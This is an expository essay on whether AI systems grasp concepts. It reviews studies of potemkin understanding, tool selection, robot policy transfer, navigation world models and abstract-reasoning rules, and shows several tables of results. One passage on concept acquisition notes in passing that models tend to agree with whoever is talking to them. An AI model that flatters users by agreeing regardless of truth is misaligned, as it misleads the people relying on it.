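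A shared pattern of errors would not be conclusive either. Different processes can have the same weakness, and a language model may repeat human mistakes because it learned from text that contains them. An error, like a success, is informative only to the extent that it would be unlikely under other explanations.

### Combining many tasks

The worked example used two tests, but the same reasoning can combine the results of dozens. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) does this for artificial agents that search for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. One task hides a reward behind one of three walls. To get it, an agent has to understand that the reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there over ramps.

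If the agent fails, any of these abilities could be missing. But if it does well on other tasks that require difficult navigation, and on others that require a good memory, it becomes more likely that it lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. Experimenters who tested dogs with quarter-turns, screens and delays reasoned in much the same way, but without mathematical models.

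Burden and colleagues first describe what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is. They then draw a "measurement layout", a diagram of which abilities and biases should affect success, with an equation for each connection. Finally, a computer estimates the levels of ability that would best explain an agent's scores. Factor analysis and similar methods need scores from many subjects, but this method can describe one subject from its own results, which would be useful to a researcher studying a single orangutan such as Padana.

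In one demonstration they applied a simple layout to 68 agents from a competition, each tested on 69 tasks. It included navigation, eyesight, a preference for left or right, and random error. Leaving out the last two, the chance of success is roughly

*P*(success) = σ(*N* − *d*) × σ(*V* − *s*)

where *N* is the agent's ability to navigate, *d* is how hard the reward is to reach, *V* is its eyesight and *s* is how hard the reward is to see. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and rises as ability exceeds demand. Burden and colleagues multiply the two terms because neither ability can make up for the lack of the other. An agent that navigates perfectly still fails if it cannot see the reward.

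The agents' success rates on the tasks ranged from 4 to 99 per cent. Agents that were better at navigation tended to have better eyesight too, but some in the middle of the range were noticeably better at one than the other. An average score would have hidden this difference, which is needed to predict how an agent will perform on a new task.

This approach deals well with auxiliary demands because it includes them in the calculation. It helps less with Povinelli's objection, because the computer can compare only the explanations that researchers have put into the layout. If an agent finds hidden rewards by following the rule "go to the wall where the reward was last visible", and the layout omits that rule, the computer will count the agent's successes as evidence of object permanence. Adding the rule helps only if in some tasks the rule and object permanence lead to different choices. If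 researchers cannot devise such a task, more scores will not distinguish the two explanations, and they may have to look for the rule inside the agent, which is easier with a machine than with an ape.

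## Language models that explain a concept and then misapply it

A language model can describe a hammer more fully than most people can, though it has never held one. It can explain that the heavy head gives the blow its force, that a claw hammer also pulls nails out, and that a joiner usually strikes a chisel with a mallet instead. Padana, by contrast, cracked 19 nuts with a log but could not have explained what the log was for.

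The orangutan's success didn't show whether she had the concept of a hammer, and a language model's description of one leaves a similar question open. The model was trained on many descriptions of hammers, so it might produce another without being able to do much else with the concept. People who can say what a hammer is can nearly always apply the concept, but we need an experiment to find out whether the same is true of a language model.

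### Exams made for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start with why exams work. An examiner can't ask about every possible haiku, but a student who can define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables has usually understood the idea, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will give the wrong definition and also write haiku with an extra syllable in the middle line, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

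Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it on everything else.

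Language models have their own set of possible interpretations of a concept, *F*ₗ. If every interpretation in *F*ₗ is also in the human set, *F*ₕ, a keystone tests a model as well as it tests a person. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it can answer the keystone correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

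This argument leaves open that models understand some things, but it implies that we need extra evidence before we can read a model's exam mark as we would a student's. The same applies to the false-belief test. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk comparing models with animals, infants and patients, goes further and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

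### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To find out how often models have this problem, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme. Nine came from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then tested whether a model could use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three ways:

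- To classify, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from competitions held after the model's training, games devised by economics students, and 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- To generate, it produced an instance under some constraints, for instance one about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
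- To edit, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on each task. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model produced examples and non-examples of each concept and later had to say which were which.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Disagreed with itself |
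|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

These error rates are high for models that had just defined the concepts correctly. Even when passing the keystone also required classifying several examples correctly, the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

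The published classification rates are twice as high as those in the table. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. It gets (1 − *k*)/2 of all the questions wrong, and doubling that gives 1 − *k*, the share it did not know. Their overall rate of 0.55 is what we would see if models knew 45 per cent of the answers and guessed the others. If models get questions wrong for other reasons, the doubled rate does not measure the share they did not know.

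*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. But the post's corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had never doubled. Removing the doubling from classification alone changes it from looking like the models' worst task to looking like their best.

### Whether a wrong answer is a misunderstanding

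Some of the failures may come from auxiliary demands. In the generation task, a model must meet a set of constraints as well as use the concept, and the game theory constraints were strict. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of "Pareto optimal" outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18 and 27 per cent of those about psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 per cent of the game theory examples but failed 63 per cent of the generation tasks. Such a model seems to know what the concept covers but to have trouble building a table that meets the constraints.

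One of the printed instructions for symmetric games, taken literally, is impossible to follow. It requires every number in the table to be different, counting both players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game the players get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action, so some numbers have to appear twice. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers, so it does not explain the overall result, but failures to follow this instruction should not count as misunderstandings.

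The test on psychological biases has a different problem, which is that its correct answers are open to dispute. Models misclassified between 31 and 41 per cent of the Reddit posts, but three psychologists set the correct answers by majority vote, based on a stranger's account of an argument. Competent people may disagree about whether someone who worries about a secretive girlfriend is showing "naive cynicism".

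For this reason, the experiment badly needed a group of people doing the same tasks, and it had none. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they picked those examples to illustrate the point. The LessWrong author objects that some students memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that other people can give examples of an idea they cannot define. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The LessWrong author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems right for haiku but less certain for Pareto optimality.

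In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and it recognised that the words did not rhyme when asked about the result. Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give".

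Many people have written a bad line of verse and seen afterwards that it was bad. By Colin Allen's standard, noticing one's own mistake is evidence *for* having the concept. GPT-4o meets this standard only in part, because it noticed its mistake only when asked, and we do not know whether it would have done better next time. It could still have the concept and have failed only in applying it, since language models never hear words, which must make rhyming harder.

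The formal definition doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. It counts any interpretation that differs from *f\** on even one example as a misunderstanding, so by this definition a woman who knows exactly what a haiku is but once miscounts the syllables has misunderstood haiku. A pattern in the mistakes, such as eight syllables in every middle line, would suggest a misunderstanding rather than a slip.

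### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a model has a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or no settled idea of it. They concluded from the test in the last column of the table that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept.

That seems true of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases, compared with the half expected from guessing. But inconsistency is a poor explanation of misapplied concepts in general. Claude 3.5 was among the least consistent models but made the fewest mistakes in generating and editing. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet got more than half of its edits wrong. Its mistakes must come from something else, perhaps a consistent misunderstanding or the difficulty of the tasks.

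The second procedure began with a model that had correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The model wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them, and graded its answers in a separate query. It also wrote and graded subtly wrong answers, so that it could not succeed by approving everything. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, or 0.62 when doubled.

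Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. They reason that a rejected answer always reveals a misunderstanding, by the grader if the answer was right and by the model that gave it if the answer was wrong. The count misses cases where both go wrong together. In their example, Claude correctly concludes that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marks this answer wrong. Claude may not have a firm grasp of "third cousin", or it may have lost track of a generation. The figure is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every error it counts is a misunderstanding.

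Peter West, Nouha Dziri and colleagues had earlier described a related gap in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), proposing that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do so. They asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images, and the models often answered wrongly, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. Dziri said that for people, by contrast, "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text".

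West's team found that models were better at producing content than at understanding it, while the potemkin experiment mostly found that they were better at defining concepts than at using them. The results on psychological biases fit both findings, because models wrote good examples of biases but classified other people's examples badly. Dziri's claim about people is a little too strong, since young children speak grammatically before they can judge grammar. But the gap between the two abilities can be unusually large in models.

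### Newer models and related gaps

The potemkin experiment used only models from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on newer models comes from different tests, so we can't tell from it whether the potemkin rate has risen or fallen, but several of these tests also compare what a model can state with what it can do.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes closest to showing this pattern. Three models had to work out the laws of an invented world, in which very different quantities all decayed at the same rate, and then make predictions. None of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Claude discovered the law in four of five attempts, but every attempt had failed by the third stage. In a typical failure, a model stated the new law correctly and then calculated its answer from ordinary physics. A student with years of training in ordinary physics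 might also fall back on the old formulas.

Models can apply a rule reliably when it is easy to apply. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), 16 models that can process images had to learn a visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. When the experimenters gave them the rule, 15 of the 16 applied it correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. Many could not discover the rule themselves, even when a written description replaced the images. So models are not generally unable to apply what they can state, and a potemkin rate depends a good deal on which concepts and tasks the tester picks.

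Listing is also harder for models than judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an item belongs in a set of acceptable answers with how well they list the set. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. In the simplest kind of problem, their listing scores were lower by 0.26 and 0.08. Both models had a large gap on computer code. This gap alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because people who have the concept "bird" can also recognise far more birds than they can list.

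*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct method for solving a problem but fails to follow it. The gap disappears if a separate program carries out the method. This suggests that the model had the right method but lost track of details while following it, such as which pieces were still on a board. Similarly, a person can know the rules of chess but be unable to play blindfold.

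Asking for the definition only after a failure can make the gap between explaining a concept and applying it look larger than it is. In *CORE* (2025), models that had got a mathematics exercise wrong could usually describe the concept behind it correctly. This shows that knowing a definition is not enough for success, but not how often models that know the definition fail, because the count leaves out those that knew it and succeeded.

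The 94 per cent figure overstates how well models grasp even the definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models detect when a term appears in the wrong context but cannot reliably judge definitions, and reject some correct ones. A model might therefore define a term well but reject another correct definition of it.

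Models can also act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes models that do this, and others that diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. It proposes that understanding requires correct actions that result from correct explanations. People would find this standard hard to meet. Ball players catch balls while holding false beliefs about how their eyes move, much as a model can add correctly and give a false account of how it did so.

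### Choosing a hammer from a picture

Rhymes and definitions test language models on words, which they handle best. Hammers are used for physical tasks, so asking a model to choose a tool for a particular task is a fairer comparison with Padana's nut task. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children, adults and language models what to use when the usual tool was missing. For drawing a circle without a compass, for example, the choices included a ruler, which is associated with compasses, and a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children and adults mostly chose the object that would work, and the models did so less reliably.

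This is a good transfer test because someone who relies on word associations will tend to choose the ruler. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the same sort of problem in pictures, alongside easier ones. Each of its about 1,000 questions shows several numbered objects and describes a job. The model has to give the numbers of the objects it would use, or answer "None".

At the easiest level, the picture contains the obvious tool, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables. The middle level has three kinds of problem. In the first, the model has to choose between similar tools by their properties. One example the team drafted requires a rubber mallet rather than a hammer, to tap tiles into place without damaging them. The second kind needs several objects together, such as a remote control and its batteries. In the third, the obvious tool is broken. At the hardest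 level there is no standard tool, and the model has to find a substitute, such as a coin to turn a slotted screw.

Zhang and colleagues tested 32 models and five people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the highest- and lowest-scoring people and for four of the stronger models.

| | Obvious tool | Similar tools | Several tools | Broken tool | Substitute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
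| Best person | 96 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 89 | 93 |
| Worst person | 92 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 64 | 50 | 37 | 46 | 62 |
| o3 | 93 | 67 | 47 | 23 | 50 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 36 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 74 | 46 | 31 | 52 | 40 | 52 |

GPT-5 and o3 roughly matched people when the right tool was the obvious one, but fell well behind when they could not choose correctly from the tool's name alone. Broken tools are the most interesting case because they separate what a tool is for from what it can currently do. A cracked plunger is still a plunger, but it will not clear a drain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models associate tools with jobs and have little grasp of how the tools work.

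Their further experiment suggests that the models' errors came partly from failing to detect the damage. A model that has learned that cracked plungers are useless will still choose one if it misses the crack. They built a system that cut each object out of the picture and had the model inspect it separately before answering. GPT-5's score on broken tools rose from 37 to 55 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 36 to 46. Both remained far below the lowest-scoring person's 90 per cent, so missed damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though one closer look may not have been enough for the models to detect all of it.

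High scores on broken tools are also hard to interpret. Prismatic-7B, a small model, got 56 per cent of them right, more than any other model, but only 7 per cent of obvious tools. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it tended to answer "None" to everything. A weaker tendency to answer "None" could also explain why Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did comparatively well on broken tools and comparatively badly on obvious ones. One could test this by counting how often they answer "None" when the picture contains a working tool.

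Newer models have taken a harder test with a similar name, PhysTool-Bench. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models crowded scenes, such as a workshop, with between eight and nine tools on average. The models had to pick exactly the tools a job required and put them in the right order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 21 per cent of the jobs and GPT-5.2 for 11 per cent. Gemini succeeded on 34.5 per cent of the jobs that needed two tools, but only 0.5 per cent of those that needed six or more.

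People find this test hard too. One member of the research team tried 100 of the jobs and got 38 per cent exactly right, including 75 per cent of those in fields they knew well. If extra tools do not count as mistakes, the person scored 49 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32 per cent. This comparison is weak because it relies on one insider, and the answer key may have favoured Gemini, which had helped to check it.

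Ma and colleagues blame a lack of "functional commonsense" more than poor perception, but their figures only partly support this. They examined 100 of Gemini's failures. When asked simply to list what was in the picture, Gemini named 41 per cent of the tools it had wrongly left out, so it apparently recognised them but did not see that the task required them. The other 59 per cent were hidden, too small, or visible but never recognised.

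They also point out that a specialised object detector found more of the tools than any model did. However, the detector received a list of the tools to look for, while the models had the harder task of naming them unaided.

### Whether text can supply the concept

If models misjudge tools, it may be because they learned about them from the wrong kind of source. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a general case for this in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Sugawara and Tsugita retell in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023). Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages without knowing what any of them are about, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when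 the other islander asks how to build a catapult from coconuts or what to do about an angry bear, it has no basis for an answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the expressions, so by this definition it cannot learn the relation. Many people find this persuasive for a word like "hammer". A dictionary can lead from "hammer" to "nail" and from "nail" to "metal", but if every word leads only to other words, it is hard to see how any of them could refer to a lump of steel. On this view, perception and action must connect at least some words to things, which philosophers and computer scientists call grounding.

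*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes some later versions of the argument. Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded understanding of the world. Goddu and colleagues reply that this is not knowledge in the human sense.

The bear is not a convincing test of understanding, however. Sugawara and Tsugita cite the objection that a model trained on enough text may well have learned how to use a stick against a bear. A person might also give useless advice, and no one would conclude that she had misunderstood the question. Even if the octopus gave a good answer, Bender and Koller's definition would still rule out understanding, so their conclusion follows from the definition and the story adds little support.

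The main alternative is that a concept depends on its inferential role, meaning which thoughts lead to it and which follow from it. Someone with the concept "hammer" infers that a hammer can crack a nut, that a foam one cannot, and that a carpenter without one will be annoyed. Much of this can be learned from text. This view also fits many of our own concepts, since few people who can think about uranium have seen any. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) found that the larger and better language models of the time organized concepts in a more human-like way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat the lack of a body as proof that a model only manipulates symbols.

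The potemkin results are a problem for defenders of inferential role, though. If having a concept consists in drawing the right inferences, a model that defines a slant rhyme and then misclassifies examples has failed at the very ability that was supposed to be sufficient for having the concept. Grounding theorists can explain such errors more easily, but they have more trouble explaining the correct inferences that models draw. In a survey conducted before these experiments, researchers were about evenly split, with 51 per cent thinking that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

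A model might also get its concepts from the people whose words it uses, just as Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis despite his mistaken idea of it. If models can have concepts on the same terms, a potemkin about haiku is a false belief about haiku rather than a missing concept.

It is doubtful that language models fully qualify. The patient accepted a correction from a doctor, and presumably would not have accepted it from a stranger. Models are known to tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so their acceptance of a correction is weaker evidence that they are trying to use the word as experts do. The patient will also remember that arthritis is a disease of the joints, whereas an ordinary language model does not keep learning from its conversations and will make the same mistake with the next person. An experimenter could test the first point by offering a model one true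 and one false correction about the same word and seeing whether it accepts only the true one.

Most of the models in the tool tests have trained on pictures as well as text, so they are no longer in the octopus's position, but they still have no history of doing things. Patients with apraxia show that someone can know what a hammer is for without being able to use it, but most of them had used hammers before they fell ill. A person born without hands is a better comparison, and nobody doubts that such a person can know what a hammer is. It is therefore hard to argue that having the concept requires handling the tool, though it may still require living among people who do.

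PhysToolBench offers a little evidence on whether general-purpose models do poorly with tools because they lack experience of action. It includes the RoboBrain models, which are general-purpose models trained further on data from robots. The further training did not consistently help. Two RoboBrain models scored below general models of the same size (40.5 against 40.8 per cent, and 34.9 against 40.7), and the smallest scored above its counterpart (21.6 against 18.5). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the robot data contain too little about tools. The models also learned from records of what robots had done, which is closer to watching someone use a tool than to using one.

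## Machines that succeed at a task and fail on small changes to it

A robot arm trained to put bottles into baskets has practice handling bottles, which a language model describing them lacks. But it might have learned nothing about bottles beyond the movements that get them into the basket. Engineers have recently run many transfer tests on robot arms, on programs that give directions or predict orbits, and on language models that solve puzzles, and the scores usually drop. A drop is hard to interpret, because a change can also make a task harder, or even impossible, for someone who has the concept.

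### Where the bottle used to be

Most of the robot tests start from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Developers use 50 human demonstrations of each task to train a policy, the program that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They then test the policy on the same tasks, with the objects in almost the same places. Recent policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

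*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, by changing one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time or nearly every time, and π0.5 succeeded about 21 per cent of the time.

The way the policies failed is more informative than their scores. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the dressing was replaced with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. It closed its gripper on nothing when the dressing was taken away, and reached for the old place when the dressing was moved. When the instruction was changed to "fdsgfdsgsd", it made nearly the same movements as before. We would expect these mistakes from a surface rule such as "in this scene, go there and grasp".

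The policies did well when the researchers only reworded the instruction. This doesn't show that they understood it, because a policy that performs just as well when the instruction is "fdsgfdsgsd" would also be unaffected by a synonym.

A policy could also put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. Gareth Evans would expect a thinker who had both ideas to be able to combine them. However, the policy may have failed for a more mundane reason, such as being unable to continue past a point where its training examples ended.

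Rote memorisation, to which Zhou and colleagues largely attribute the original high scores, seems too simple an explanation for π0.5. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) moved the target object measured distances along one side of the table. π0.5 succeeded in all 200 trials with nothing moved, and in 91 per cent when the object was 7 centimetres from its usual place. Its success rate then fell to about 60 per cent at 14 centimetres, 40 at 21 and 11 at 28. A gripper that only repeated its old path would miss a bottle 14 centimetres away, so π0.5 must have used its camera to some extent. It seems to have learned to look for the object near the usual place.

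Some testers have also given a robot the old instruction and marked it on the changed job, because the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the job changes. Singh and Kanjilal cite an unreviewed re-run in which π0.5's score on changed jobs rose from 4 to 26 per cent once it received the right instruction. They could not establish which published scores have this fault.

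### Whether the policies of 2026 hold up

Several policies from 2026 have been tested on LIBERO-PRO. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) report policies that still mostly fail when objects move. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports one that succeeds nearly half the time, and Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, RageVLA, succeeds more often. The table gives percentages of successful trials, averaged over four groups of ten jobs. A dash marks an unavailable score.

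| Policy | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | New job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 21 | 1 (26 in the re-run) |
| Leap-VLA | – | – | 10 | 20 |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 72 | 93 | 18 | 21 |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | – | – | 42 | 48 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 93 | 59 | 52 |

RageVLA is much smaller than π0.5, but Singh and Kanjilal trained it on more than 130,000 computer-generated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects and furniture in new positions. They also gave it a separate component that lists each object and its position. To test whether RageVLA used this list, they swapped the positions among the objects and left the camera images unchanged. In the familiar layout, success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. The swap would not have affected a policy that replayed a memorised path, so this is good evidence that RageVLA's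 actions depend on its estimate of where the objects are.

These results are weaker evidence that RageVLA has a concept of a bottle. The policy can detect only the kinds of object in LIBERO, and in the hardest group of tasks it succeeded 45 per cent of the time when objects looked different, a change it had not practised. Moving an object is hardly a change for a policy that has seen objects move 130,000 times. Povinelli and Henley had the same difficulty with chimpanzees that had handled ropes for twenty years. Whether a task tests transfer depends partly on what the subject has already done. The results also come from the company that built the policy, and from a single training run.

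*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a broader test with similar results. It covers 17 policies and 42 kinds of change, including camera changes and interruptions during a job, and every policy got worse. The success rate of LingBot-VA, one of the newest, fell from 98.5 per cent to 69 when the change came before the start and to 82 when it came during the job. MolmoAct2 fell from 97 per cent to 71 and 77. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which uses a different set of changes, π0.5 fell from 97 per cent to 63.

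So the best policies of 2026 no longer drop to zero success when conditions change, but they still succeed much less often. Not all of that loss comes from lacking concepts, since a person can know what a bottle is and still fumble when someone moves the camera she is working from. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes robots that reach for missing objects and ignore nonsense instructions, but says this behaviour is not enough to show that a policy has memorised its movements.

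### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin experiment, had earlier looked for a similar gap in navigation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), he and his colleagues trained programs similar to language models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of turns with a starting point and a destination, and the program had to predict the next turn. The most accurate program, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99 per cent of the time.

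The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the program's directions. They fixed the intersections in their true places and added a new street only when the directions did not fit a real one. The map still contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions. The program also did much worse when the researchers kept forcing it to take detours. Detours are a good transfer test because a person who knows the streets of Manhattan can usually find another way round a closed road.

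Random slips by a program with the right map are not enough to explain the impossible streets. Vafa's team took correct routes and introduced errors at the same rate as the program's. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the program's routes.

But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the internals of the same program and concluded that it has an accurate map but loses track of its position. Vafa's comparison represents a different kind of error, that of a navigator who occasionally writes down the wrong turn. If a navigator with an accurate map is wrong about her position by three blocks, her errors will be related to one another, and a map reconstructed from them might include some very strange streets.

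The program's behaviour gives this explanation some support. Its training rides started 9 moves from the destination, while half of the test rides required at least 32. It reached the destination on 81 per cent of these longer rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent. With forced detours, which usually took it further from its destination, it made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent.

Another of Vafa's tests used pairs of routes that end at the same corner. If the program tracks both routes correctly, any continuation it rates as likely after one should also be likely after the other. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the program's consistency score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The evidence about where the routes ended had not changed, so the low score seems to reflect the length of the remaining journey more than an error about the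 corner.

One could test this without looking inside the program by training it on longer rides through the same streets. If it had been losing track of its position because it had too little practice, the map drawn from its directions should become much more accurate. If it had learned a wrong map to begin with, the extra practice might also correct that, but the improvement should be smaller in parts of the city that the longer rides left out.

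### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and his colleagues turned to physics. They trained a program to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such paths by a force between two bodies,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether the program had learned anything like this law.

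Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, gives a trained program a few examples of a new task and tests how it extends them. A few examples can always be extended in many ways, and a program that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour the extension that fits those mechanics. The program did not do this when the new task was to predict forces. The researchers used a computer search to find a formula that matched its predictions, and the formula made no physical sense.

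This is a clever transfer test because the force is already implicit in a planet's path. Suppose the planet is at positions *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ at three moments separated by a short time Δ*t*. Its acceleration is approximately

(*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*²

and the force is the acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. A program that predicts *x*₃ well has therefore done most of the work of finding the force. A physics student who could do the first and had no idea how to begin the second would have learned a technique for orbits and not much mechanics.

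One reason for caution is that small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. If there are 100 positions in each circular orbit and the program misplaces the next one by a thousandth of the orbit's radius, the acceleration implied by its prediction can be wrong by about a quarter. A program can therefore predict positions very well and still represent the force poorly. Another reason is that the program's training didn't require it to represent force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early seventeenth century without Newton's law, and we would still say he understood what an orbit was.

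The result does count against the stronger claim that a program which predicts orbits well enough must have discovered gravity. The gap also matters in practice. Vafa's team found that programs that did better on the probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws.

### The right answer from the wrong rule

Unlike a robot or a navigation program, a language model can at least be asked to explain what rule it followed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

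The researchers gave the puzzles to three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. One version of the puzzles used pictures, and the other used rows of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The number version is the usual format for testing models on such puzzles.

When o3 was given the puzzles as numbers and could write and run code, it got about 76 per cent of the grids right. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73 per cent. But for about 27 per cent of its correct grids, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended concept. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people.

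In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit all the examples, although the numbers were arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude took the values that appeared least often, put them in numerical order and chose the second smallest. The answer was right, so anyone scoring only the grids would have credited Claude with a grasp of "middle".

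Accuracy could also make the models look worse than they were. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, o3 completed 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 6 and 24 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and getting the size right is an auxiliary demand if the puzzle is about "above and below".

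Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid that came with it, and in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined, it did. The rule therefore probably had something to do with the answer, but this is not proof, because a model could also have found the answer first and then devised a rule to fit.

The comparison with people is uncertain because about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, the human figure would rise from 7 to about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's classifiable rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which tended to mention cells, rows and values. Still, it is hard to compare people's vague answers with the models' precise ones.

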